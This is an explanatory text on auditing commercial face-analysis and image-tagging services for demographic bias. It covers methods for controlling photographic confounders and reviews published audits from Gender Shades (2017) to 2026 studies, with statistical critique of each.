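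In this invented example, the service detects 95% of smiles in bright photographs and 75% in dim ones, whichever group the person belongs to.

| Group | Smiles detected in bright light | In dim light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The overall 8-point gap arises because half of group B's photographs are dim, compared with a tenth of group A's. If both groups had the same mix of lighting, the gap would be zero.

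### When to adjust

Whether the auditor should report 8 points or zero depends on why the lighting differs. If the auditor took group A's pictures from staff web pages and group B's from evening events, the difference comes from how the test set was built, and adjusting for it is right. But if customers' own photographs of group B are also darker, the service will miss more of that group's smiles. The adjusted figure then shows that lighting is the cause, which helps the company fix the problem, but the two groups still get unequal results.

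Some properties of an image depend partly on the person in it. In the same light, dark skin produces darker pixels than light skin. An auditor who matched two groups on the brightness of the face would therefore compare dark-skinned people in strong light with light-skinned people in weak light, which could hide a real failure. It is safer to measure the brightness of the background or to record the lighting when taking the picture.

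*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a test of image-editing models on 84 portraits, argues against adjusting at all. The researchers left lighting, background and clothing unmatched because these vary with demographics in real collections, and they argue that matching them would introduce a new confounder. Leaving them unmatched makes sense if the aim is to measure what users experience, but it leaves the cause of any gap unclear. The researchers had already removed some of the variation in lighting by accepting only evenly lit portraits.

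*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* recommends reporting results both with and without controls, and choosing the controls based on knowledge of cause and effect in the data. An audit of a commercial service should usually present the results without controls first, provided that the test photographs resemble the customers' photographs.

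An auditor can control for the photograph in four main ways.

| Design | Held fixed | Compared | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised portraits | Lighting, pose, background and clothing | Different people under the same conditions | Everyday photographs may cause failures that the portraits don't |
| Matching or regression | The image properties that the auditor measured | Different people in similar photographs | Other properties may differ, or the adjustment may remove a real failure |
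| Deliberate degradation | The person and the original photograph | Each photograph with its degraded copy, then the size of the change in each group | The originals may still differ between groups |
| Edited pairs | Everything except one attribute, if the edit works | Two versions of the same face | The edit may change other things or leave visible traces |

### Standardised portraits

In the Chicago Face Database, everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera in the same light. This rules out many photographic explanations for a gap in scores, though hairstyles still vary. But the database also leaves out the conditions in which a service is most likely to fail.

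In *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) used these portraits to measure the effect of the background alone. They cut out 597 people with neutral expressions and pasted each one onto eight backgrounds, making 4,776 new pictures. Four were stereotypically feminine backgrounds, such as a wedding dress shop and a nursery, and four were stereotypically masculine, such as a mechanic's garage and a sports bar. On a scale from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine), crowdworkers rated the dress shop 0 and the garage 9, but they rated both the kindergarten and university classrooms a neutral 5.

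In December 2019 the team sent the portraits of 307 women and 290 men to general image taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM and Microsoft. The team recorded a person as "woman" if the reply contained more feminine than masculine tags, and as "man" if it contained more masculine tags.

| Service | Background | Tagged as women | Tagged as men | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Plain white | 128 | 359 | 110 |
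| | Dress shop | 370 | 115 | 112 |
| | Garage | 17 | 404 | 176 |
| Amazon | Plain white | 329 | 67 | 201 |
| | Dress shop | 9 | 46 | 542 |
| | Garage | 0 | 208 | 389 |

Clarifai tagged 370 people as women in the dress shop and only 17 of the same people as women in the garage. Amazon mostly stopped giving gendered tags once there was a background, and IBM gave none in either setting. Part of the drop in gendered tags may come from limits on reply length, since tags for a garage leave less room for tags about the person. Those limits can't explain why the number of people Clarifai tagged as women was nearly three times higher in the dress shop than on a plain white background.

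The background also affected some groups more than others. For each person, Barlas and colleagues measured how much the mix of tags changed between the plain portrait and the new picture. Amazon's tags changed more for women than for men on all eight backgrounds, and Clarifai's changed most for Black people on six of them. Putting everyone in front of the same background therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison, because another background could produce a different gap.

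The team used only one photograph for each setting, so the garage result could reflect that picture's colours or lighting rather than garages in general. A cut-out person in front of a garage can also look artificial. An auditor could reduce the first problem by using several photographs of each setting. The same method could also test whether the background changes scores for "smiling" or "angry".

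### Matching and regression

With ordinary photographs, an auditor can match each picture in one group to a picture in the other with similar lighting, pose and sharpness, and drop the unmatched pictures. In the example above, matching on lighting would give 100 bright pairs and 20 dim ones, so the auditor would lose 80 of the 200 smiling people in each group. Matching on several properties at once would lose more people.

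Regression keeps all the photographs. For smiling faces, a simple model is

log-odds of detecting the smile = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × dim + b₃ × group × dim

where "group" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and "dim" is 0 for bright light and 1 for dim. The gap in bright light is b₁, and the gap in dim light is b₁ + b₃. The last term matters because poor lighting may harm one group more than the other. If group A has hardly any dim photographs, though, the estimate of b₃ will be very imprecise.

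The auditor can adjust ROC-AUC for lighting by counting only pairs in which both photographs have the same lighting, then averaging the bright and dim results with the same weights for each group. This requires enough positives and negatives from each group in both kinds of light.

The choice of controls can change what a regression measures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) examines attractiveness scores for computer-generated faces with three models. The first includes only the demographic category named in the prompt. The second adds estimated age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur, and the third adds 38 further facial attributes. Blur is a property of the picture, but skin lightness is part of what distinguishes some of the groups. If a gap between white and Black faces disappeared in the second model, either blur or skin lightness could be responsible. An auditor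 should therefore add photographic properties first and features of the person separately. The controls in this study come from other classifiers, which may make different errors for different groups.

An auditor can report results for each combination of demographic group and photographic condition instead of adjusting for image properties. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did this for sex classifiers that they trained on FairFace, CelebA and UTKFace. For FairFace and UTKFace, they sorted photographs into low, medium and high levels of brightness and, separately, of image quality, which they measured by how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For CelebA, they used labels such as blur, eyeglasses and makeup.

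The largest gap was on UTKFace, where one model classified 92.3% of all faces correctly. Its accuracy was 86.6% in the worst single condition, high brightness, and 65.9% in the worst combination of demographics and conditions. Both models had gaps of more than 21 points on FairFace and about 8 points on CelebA.

Aslam and colleagues exclude very small subgroups but don't state the minimum size, and they give no confidence intervals. The lowest subgroup accuracy, 65.91%, fits 29 correct answers out of 44. If the subgroup had 44 faces, the 95% interval is roughly 52% to 80%, before correcting for its selection as the worst of many. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because if 100 subgroups of 44 faces all had a true accuracy of 92.3%, the worst would typically score about 82%.

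The remaining gap may have causes other than a combination of demographics and poor photography. Age is one of the attributes, and a subgroup of infants would be hard for anyone to classify by sex. The quality measure may also depend on the face itself. Beards and wrinkles add fine detail, so a smooth young face could count as lower quality than an old bearded one in an equally sharp photograph.

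### Degrading the same image

An auditor can also study the effect of poor photo quality by scoring a photograph, adding blur or noise, and scoring it again. The person, pose and background stay the same, so any change in score must come from the added blur or noise or from random variation in the service.

For *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) took 66,662 photographs from four collections and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage at five strengths. The damage included random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost and changes in contrast. In May 2021 they sent about 5.07 million images to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at a total cost of $17,508.

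They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original. This measure is crude, but it correlated closely (0.91) with a more precise one on 772 images in which the team marked the faces by hand.

| Collection | Comparison | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | Bright light, dim light | 7.8%, 12.5% |
| Casual Conversations | Lighter skin, darker skin | 8.5%, 9.7% |
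| Casual Conversations | Women, men | 8.9%, 9.6% |
| Adience | Women, men | 18.8%, 19.8% |
| MIAP | Women, men | 13.7%, 15.4% |
| UTKFace | Women, men | about 9.0% for both |

Lighting in the original photograph affected error rates more than skin type or sex did. The odds of an error were 9% higher for darker skin in bright light and 3% higher in dim light. Older people also had higher error rates in every collection and on every service.

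Image damage can affect attribute predictions more than face detection. Amazon's service misclassified sex in 9.1% of the original Casual Conversations images and 21.6% of the damaged ones. The error rate was 61% for images with zoom blur, the hardest kind of damage.

A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022), added three academic detectors and compared the positions of the detected faces instead of just counting them. Men were more affected than women in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and less affected in four. People with darker skin were more affected on all six detectors. The commercial services were not consistently less biased than the academic detectors, whose developers had made no special effort to reduce disparities.

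The result for men conflicts with audits of other face-analysis tasks, which tended to find more errors for women. Dooley and colleagues suspect that women's hair makes their heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this and make no claim about causes. The damage is the same for every group but the original photographs are not, so a difference in head size, lighting or sharpness could make one group's pictures easier to spoil.

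Their measure also treats the service's reply to the original image as correct, so if the service misses a face both before and after the damage, no error is counted. An auditor of concept scores can avoid this by computing the ROC-AUC against ground truth at each strength of damage. Suppose blur lowers the ROC-AUC for "smiling" from 0.97 to 0.94 in one group and from 0.95 to 0.86 in another. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.08, which a test on sharp portraits would miss. Very heavy blur could push both groups towards 0.5 and make the gap disappear, so an auditor should test several strengths.

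### Edited pairs

An edited pair is two versions of the same face that are meant to differ in one attribute, such as skin tone or a beard. If the smile score changes but the mouth doesn't, the score depends on something other than the smile.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, made an early attempt at this. The team, at Google, trained a smile classifier on CelebA, along with a generator that turns lists of numbers into faces. To edit makeup, they found the direction in those numbers that best separated faces with heavy makeup from faces without it, then moved each face along that direction. They used equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces to find it, so that adding makeup wouldn't also add a smile. The result was the average change in the smile score:

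sensitivity = average of [score(edited face) − score(original face)]

On real photographs, the classifier missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy makeup and 9.8% on those without, but it reported false smiles more often on the faces with makeup (19.0% against 12.3%). These figures can't show whether makeup itself affects the score. Editing faces to add or remove makeup gave better evidence, because some predictions flipped even though the mouth looked almost the same. But the edits sometimes changed hair or beards too, so the team couldn't attribute every flip to makeup. They chose not to edit the "Male" attribute, partly because doing so would present a set of stereotyped features as what it means to be male or female.

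*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) tested sex classifiers on both ordinary photographs and generated faces that matched on other attributes. The photographs suggested bias by sex and skin colour, whereas the generated faces suggested bias by sex, hair length, age and facial hair. If classifiers respond to generated faces as they do to real ones, some of the apparent effect of skin colour may have come from features correlated with it.

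*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that this can't be taken for granted. Xu tested four aesthetic scorers, models that rate how good a picture looks. Developers use them to choose training images and rank the output of image generators. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 real faces from FairFace and 54 generated images of people, making seven versions of each.

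LAION-Aesthetics, one of the four scorers, scored darker skin 0.211 points higher than lighter skin on the generated images but 0.032 points lower on the real faces. An audit of generated faces alone would have got both the size and the direction of this disparity wrong. Xu compared three measures for each scorer, and only four of the 12 comparisons were significant in opposite directions on the two sets of images. In others, the effect shrank, disappeared or was never significant.

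Xu attributes the difference to how the generator draws light and dark skin. That explanation is incomplete, because each comparison was between versions of the same image, which should cancel out differences in how the generator drew the originals. The generated images also came from only three scenes, so they may not represent generated faces in general.

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and another scorer, PickScore, gave about the highest score to the unedited picture and lower scores to versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu then applied the same change to everything except the skin. This lowered the LAION-Aesthetics score 0.81 times as much as changing the skin had (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19), so the drop was probably caused by the editing rather than by skin tone. Auditors of concept scores can run the same check by making an edit of similar strength that doesn't change the attribute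 they are testing.

Xu sets three conditions for a valid edit: it must leave the pose and composition unchanged, it must be reversible without leaving traces, and a reliable measure must confirm how much the attribute changed. Small changes in skin lightness met all three, while changes in body width met none. Even a valid change in skin lightness tests the effect of skin tone rather than ethnicity.

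Human reviewers can remove bad edits, but they may leave few usable image pairs. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an image-editing model to change sex-related features, such as facial hair and jawline, in real photographs. After five annotators reviewed each pair, the team kept only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from another collection. A second panel judged that about 96% of the remaining CelebA edits had changed the person's apparent sex correctly, and that a similar share had left hair colour and smiling unchanged. The remaining faces may be the easiest to edit, so they may not represent the full collection.

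Jung and colleagues then tested whether a classifier that treats both versions of a face alike also has equal error rates for men and women. They trained models to detect blond hair in CelebA. The group gap below is the largest difference between men and women in true or false positive rates on the original test photographs.

| Training method | Predictions that flip when sex is edited | Group gap | Predictions that flip when hair length is edited |
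|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Rewards equal treatment of edited pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Also reduces reliance on hair length | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The second method nearly eliminated the flips but slightly widened the gap between the sexes. The sex edits were designed to keep hair length unchanged, so a model could pass the test while still relying on hair length, which differs between men and women in the original photographs. Reducing that reliance cut the gap to 13.2 points.

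A commercial service could pass a test with edited pairs for the same reason and still make far more mistakes for one sex. An auditor who finds no change between the two versions still has to compare error rates on unedited photographs.

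## What published audits of commercial services found

The best-known audits of commercial face analysis took place between 2017 and 2020. Companies have since replaced or withdrawn many of the models tested, so the figures describe past products. The audits still show which disparities companies fixed and how much a result can depend on the choice of images and metric.

### Sex classification in 2017

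In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, distinguished women from men. The test set had one official portrait of each of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators recorded each person's sex from the name, title and photograph, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru classed types I to III as lighter skin and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race partly because people within one racial category can look very different.

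They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and published these error rates.

| Group | People, roughly | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of mistakes among faces a service labelled as women (or as men). But the Microsoft and IBM figures are consistent with the overall rates only if each is the share of a group that the service misclassified, which is also how the press read them. The 6.0% figure for lighter women on Face++ may be a mistake, since that service's overall rate implies about 10%. Neither point changes the main result. The 95% interval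 for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on darker women runs from about 16% to 26%, so chance can't explain the gap between them and lighter men.

Differences between the photographs might have explained the disparity in error rates. Most of the lighter-skinned people were European and nearly all the darker-skinned people were African, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where all the portraits came from the same parliament. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker women and IBM 33.1%, and neither made any errors on lighter women. The South African sample had only about 27 lighter women, so their true error rate could be as high as 11%, which is still far below the rates for darker women.

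### The retest in August 2018

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage. IBM released a new model in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months. A follow-up audit on 21 August 2018 tested the updated services on the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Service | Darker women misclassified, 2017 | Darker women misclassified, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2018 |
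|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |

The companies named in the first audit improved most on the group with the most errors, while Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the second audit, did about as badly as the named companies had in 2017. This is consistent with the idea that public naming makes companies act, but it doesn't prove it, because Amazon and Kairos had no 2017 result and may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their models to portraits like those in the test set. They didn't have the test set itself, but the 2018 paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it, as IBM did.

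IBM and Microsoft cited the first audit when they announced their updates. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft expanded its training data and reported error rates up to 20 times lower for people with darker skin. Kairos's founder publicly took the problem seriously. Amazon still sells sex classification, but nobody can now repeat the test on two of the three original services, because IBM left the market in 2020 and Microsoft has retired the feature.

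### Amazon's objection

Amazon disputed the result in January 2019, mainly through Matt Wood, then general manager of AI at its cloud division. As VentureBeat reported, the company complained that the researchers hadn't stated a confidence threshold, and Wood said Amazon recommended 99%. The company had released a significant update in November 2018, after the test, and said its own tests of a newer version found no difference in accuracy between ethnicities. Wood added that nobody could judge the accuracy of face recognition from results on face analysis.

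The researchers had accepted whichever label the service scored higher, however narrow the margin. They agreed that thresholds can change the result, citing IBM as an example. IBM counted only labels with a confidence above 99% when it ran its own rebuilt version of the test, and so reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, compared with 16.97% in the retest. ITIF used the same two figures to criticise the audit, but wrongly attributed the 16.97% to the original study, which had found 34.7%.

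A high confidence threshold turns some mistakes into missing labels. Suppose a service misclassifies 30 of 100 darker-skinned women, and at a threshold of 99% it keeps 60 of the labels, two of them wrong. The error rate among labelled faces drops from 30% to about 3%, but 40 women get no label. If the same threshold removes only two labels for 100 lighter-skinned men, the disparity remains in the number of missing labels. Something similar probably happened with IBM's service. In 2017 its confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a threshold of 99% would have removed more of the women's labels. A fair test would report both error rates and missing labels at several thresholds.

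Amazon was right that the audit tested a model it had since replaced. Many audits are out of date by the time they appear, which is a reason to test again. Amazon's Wood reported no false matches on parliamentary portraits and a million other images, but a false match is an error in face recognition, so this result is not evidence against the finding about sex labels. On face recognition, the researchers later cited a separate study of 189 algorithms by the US standards institute NIST. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

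### Ages and smiles

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to other tasks. In October 2019, the team sent photographs of 80 celebrities to Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. The celebrities included 20 darker-skinned women, 20 lighter-skinned women, 20 darker-skinned men and 20 lighter-skinned men, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. The table gives overall accuracy, with the gap in percentage points between the best and worst groups in brackets.

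| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.9% (0.25) | 99.8% (0.50) | 86.0% (19.10) |
| Age, to within eight years | 74.1% (29.47) | 58.4% (29.10) | 55.2% (11.21) |
| Smiling | 79.9% (8.02) | 94.2% (9.75) | 56.2% (3.00) |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no accuracy gap left in sex classification, the task on which earlier audits had criticised them. In age classification, both were about 29 points less accurate for darker women than for the best group. Clarifai, whose sex classification nobody had publicly audited, still had a 19-point gap on that task. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors measure. These results are consistent with that, but all the data come from one month, so they can't show whether the age gap had changed since 2017.

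The researchers also doubt that equal accuracy for both sexes is always progress. They argue that automatic sex labels can still harm transgender and non-binary people.

Amazon and Microsoft detected smiles more accurately in women than in men, by 9 and 4.5 points, which reversed the usual direction. Both did worst on lighter-skinned men. Clarifai's gap was small, but its accuracy of 56% was little better than guessing, because half the faces were smiling. Each group's 400 pictures show only 20 people. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those pictures provide about as much evidence as 83 pictures of different people. Amazon's gap of nearly 10 points would probably still be significant, but Microsoft's gap of 8 points might not be.

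### Which words taggers choose

A general tagger picks a few words from thousands to describe an image, so auditors have compared the words it gives different people. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) sent the 597 neutral portraits in the Chicago Face Database to taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM, Imagga and Microsoft. Everyone in the portraits wears the same clothing, so dress can't explain differences in the tags, but the experiments with backgrounds showed that even a plain background can affect them.

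The services' tags often implied a person's sex, and some services were often wrong. Of the 597 people, 307 were women, but Imagga's tags implied that 465 people were men and one was a woman, while Microsoft's implied 434 men and 13 women. Clarifai and IBM used feminine tags more often, but the odds that their tags implied the correct sex were lower for Black people than for Asian people, by a factor of 0.42 for Clarifai and 0.57 for IBM.

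Clarifai assigned tags about looks, such as "cute", "pretty" and "attractive", to 72% of the portraits, and Imagga did so for 98%. Both used more of these tags for women than for men, and Clarifai used fewer for Black people than for any other group. Google had only one such tag, "beauty", and applied it to 32 people, all women. Clarifai applied "intelligence" to 53 men and two women.

There is no correct number of "cute" tags, so Kyriakou and colleagues judged the services by whether they treated groups alike. But the Chicago portraits come with human ratings of attractiveness. In *What is Beautiful Continues to be Good*, Matsangidou and Otterbacher compared these ratings with tags they collected from Clarifai, Microsoft, IBM and Imagga in July and August 2018. The correlation between a person's rating and the share of flattering tags was 0.25 for Clarifai and 0.32 for Imagga. The ratings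 therefore account for only about 6% and 10% of the variation in that share, though Matsangidou and Otterbacher call the relationship strong. Their list of flattering words also included "smile" and "casual", which may not concern looks.

All four taggers used slightly more positive words for people whom the raters found more attractive, even after Matsangidou and Otterbacher controlled for sex and race. Attractiveness explained well under 1% of the variation, compared with up to 4% for sex and up to 3% for race. The ratings can't show whether Clarifai was unfair to Black people, because the raters compared each person only with others of the same race and sex.

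### Portraits without a person

In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues counted the Chicago portraits that got no tag for a human being, such as "person", "people" or "human". Amazon and Microsoft always returned one. IBM failed to return one for one portrait, Imagga for eight, Clarifai for 12 (including two it tagged "no person") and Google for 492. Google returned no such tag for 94% of the women and 70% of the men.

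The researchers examine the omission of labels such as "person" as a form of dehumanisation. Google's service may often have left out "person" because it returns only ten labels by default, and the label ranked just below that cutoff. The sample Google replies that Kyriakou and colleagues printed have exactly ten labels, mostly parts of the face such as "chin" and "eyebrow". An auditor could have tested this explanation by requesting a longer list.

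Google returned "face" for 482 of those 492 portraits. The other ten, all of Black people, got neither kind of tag. They included nine of the 104 Black women in the database and none of the 203 other women, a difference well beyond chance. Longer lists might have recovered the missing tags here too, but the default list still gave different results for these women.

### Labels that are correct and biased

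Even if all the labels a service returns are correct, it can return different kinds of labels for different groups of people. Schwemmer and colleagues showed this with Google's service, using official portraits of members of the US Congress and pictures those members tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. At least three crowdworkers checked the labels on each of 9,250 tweeted pictures. They mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected labels taken at random from other pictures, so the service was accurate by the usual standard.

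On the official portraits, women got an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits and men 1.8, after the researchers adjusted for age, race and party. Men got 4.7 labels about occupation and women 3.0, although everyone had the same job. Google assigned only one occupation, "television presenter", to women more often than to men. More than half of the women got the label "hairstyle" but hardly any men did, although women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. The researchers found no substantial effects of ethnicity.

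Bias of this kind can mislead anyone who uses the labels as data. Google gave the label "girl" to about 5% of the pictures that congresswomen tweeted, against 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. It also gave that label to official portraits of the congresswomen, so some of the "girls" in the tweeted pictures were probably politicians. A researcher who used the label to count pictures of children could therefore overestimate how many the women posted.

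Google's object detector, a separate feature, also missed women more often than men. It found a person in 75.5% of the women's portraits and 85.8% of the men's. In the tweeted pictures, it found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men whom the crowdworkers saw.

The label "smile" had one of the largest differences, with Google applying it to more than 90% of the congresswomen and fewer than 25% of the congressmen. One of the researchers counted smiles by hand and found them on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. If all of Google's "smile" labels were right, the service detected nearly all the women's smiles and fewer than three in ten of the men's. Schwemmer and colleagues consider this comparison uncertain because many expressions were borderline, and they advise researchers to avoid the label.

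The cut-off may partly explain the difference. Google returned only labels that scored at least 0.5, so a small difference in scores would produce a large difference in labels if many men's smiles scored just below 0.5 and many women's just above. The celebrity audit found lower accuracy on men's smiles at Microsoft and Amazon too, so the problem may not have been limited to Google.

The researchers found similar patterns when they ran the portraits through Amazon's and Microsoft's image-labelling services. Amazon labelled some men "attorney" or "executive" and some women "teen", "girl" or "kid", although nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft's labels for women included "cake" and "kitchen" where the images showed neither.

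Google stopped using "man" and "woman" as labels in 2020. This removed one source of sex bias, but it doesn't address bias in the choice of other labels, such as "hairstyle" or "television presenter".

### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Many recent audits test models that anyone can download, perhaps because researchers can run them without a vendor's permission. In 2024, Leu and colleagues tested three such classifiers that screen for sexual content, including the safety checker in a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They used about 22,700 harmless pictures from two collections, so every flag was a false positive.

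| Classifier | Women flagged, first collection | Men flagged, first collection | Women flagged, second collection | Men flagged, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance (Stable Diffusion) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The gap depends heavily on the classifier and the pictures. The first collection came from the web with little selection, and its pictures of women may show more bare skin than its pictures of men, which would account for part of the difference. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image influenced the decision, and for CLIP-classifier these were mainly women's faces. In one picture, the map highlighted a woman's face but not the man beside her, who wore much less.

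All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often. CLIP-classifier's rates in the first collection were 8.4% for lighter skin and 1.9% for darker skin. Leu and colleagues urge caution because there were eight times as many lighter-skinned people. But 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people are enough to put their rate between about 1% and 3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test contained no sexual images, so it couldn't measure how many the classifiers would miss, and a classifier that never flagged anything would have had no false positives and no disparity.

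In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight multimodal language models. One was commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is no longer the company's latest. They asked 69 questions on hiring, law and healthcare about each of 1,505 adult faces from UTKFace. Some questions supplied the evidence, for instance by stating that a job candidate met all the requirements. Others asked for something a face can't show, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, so the right answer was "Cannot tell". These are three of the eight sets of results on the multiple-choice questions.

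| Model | Right answers | Guesses where the face can't show the answer | Largest group gap in guesses | Largest group gap in adverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 points | 6.2 points |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap in guesses because it guessed almost every time, for everyone. An audit that reported only that gap would have ranked it the fairest model. GPT-5.2 rarely guessed, so most of its wrong answers were probably on questions that supplied the evidence, where it may not have given a definite answer.

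Khazaie and colleagues also warn that the ratio between two groups can be large even when the gap is small. If a model gives an adverse answer for 0.1% of one group and 0.3% of another, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, but the second group gets adverse answers three times as often. The largest gaps are also less reliable because some groups were small. Only 110 of the faces were of people aged 60 or over, and 83 were in the "Other" racial category.

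The questions concern inferences a model shouldn't make from a face, not whether it recognises smiles or beards equally well across groups. The audits of 2017 to 2020 therefore remain the main evidence here on how commercial services label visible features.

### ROC-AUC by group

None of these audits measures a commercial service's ROC-AUC for a facial concept in each group. Some services didn't return the scores needed to compute it. In 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", while IBM also returned a confidence score. In other audits, researchers had scores but used them only to filter labels. Matsangidou and Otterbacher kept Imagga tags that scored above 0.30, and Schwemmer and colleagues checked labels that scored at least 0.75 on tweeted pictures.

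| Audit | What the researchers compared across groups |
|---|---|
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Error rates for sex |
| Raji and colleagues | Accuracy for sex, age, smiling and names, and average precision for finding faces |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | Presence and number of tags |
| Matsangidou and Otterbacher | Share of flattering and positive tags, accuracy of implied sex |
| Barlas and colleagues | Portraits without a tag for a human being |
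| Schwemmer and colleagues | Label frequencies and missed people |
| Leu and colleagues | False positive rates |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Right, unsupported and adverse answers |

The published error rates from 2017 still allow a rough calculation of ROC-AUC for the concept "woman" in each of the two skin-type groups. As with yes-or-no answers from a language model, the ROC-AUC is the average of the shares of women and men labelled correctly. For Microsoft and darker skin, that is (0.792 + 0.940) / 2 = 0.866.

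The scores behind the labels could give a different value, between 0.74 and 0.99. The value is lowest if the only pairs in the correct order are those in which both labels are right (0.792 × 0.940 = 0.74). It is highest if the only pairs in the wrong order are those in which both labels are wrong (1 − 0.208 × 0.060 = 0.99).

| Service | Skin type | ROC-AUC from the labels | Possible range from the hidden scores |
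|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Darker | 0.866 | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| Microsoft | Lighter | 0.992 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| IBM | Darker | 0.767 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
| IBM | Lighter | 0.963 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

On the labels that customers received, the gap is about 0.13 for Microsoft and 0.20 for IBM. But for each company the two ranges overlap, so Microsoft's model, for example, could have ranked women above men equally well for both skin types, at about 0.985. The extra errors would then have come from where a shared threshold fell on each group's scores. The error rates alone don't show whether this happened or whether the model was worse at telling women from men among darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru complained at the time that the services didn't let users examine other thresholds.

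### An audit that a vendor commissioned

HackerRank sells online coding tests that employers give to job applicants. Its image-analysis system takes webcam pictures during a test and checks them for signs of cheating. It flags a candidate if it finds no face in 90% of the pictures, more than one face in any picture, or different faces at different times. In June 2024 HackerRank ran its own test of the system on images from FairFace. BABL AI, an auditing firm, reviewed that test and gave it a passing opinion dated 22 July 2024.

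The audit's "selection rate" was the share of images that the system didn't flag. It was 1.000 for both sexes, every ethnic group and every combination of sex and ethnicity, so every group's impact ratio was also 1.000.

The size of the test is unclear. HackerRank describes a random sample of 100 images per category, which would make 1,400 images for FairFace's 14 combinations of race and sex, but the results table adds up to 28,000. The table also includes four times as many Asian people as white people, apparently because HackerRank merged four FairFace groups into "Asian". One of those groups was Middle Eastern people, whom US employment categories have traditionally counted as white.

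With 2,000 images in the smallest groups, a rate of 1.000 means that at most one image per group was flagged. If none were, the true false-flag rate on such images is probably below 0.15% in each group. Any disparity on images like FairFace's is therefore too small to matter much.

The result can't show how the groups would compare on harder pictures. Suppose the detector reports a face when its confidence is at least 0.50, and it gives 0.99 to every face in group A and 0.60 to every face in group B. Both groups have a selection rate of 1.000. If poor webcam lighting lowers every confidence by 0.20, the detector still reports every face in group A but none in group B.

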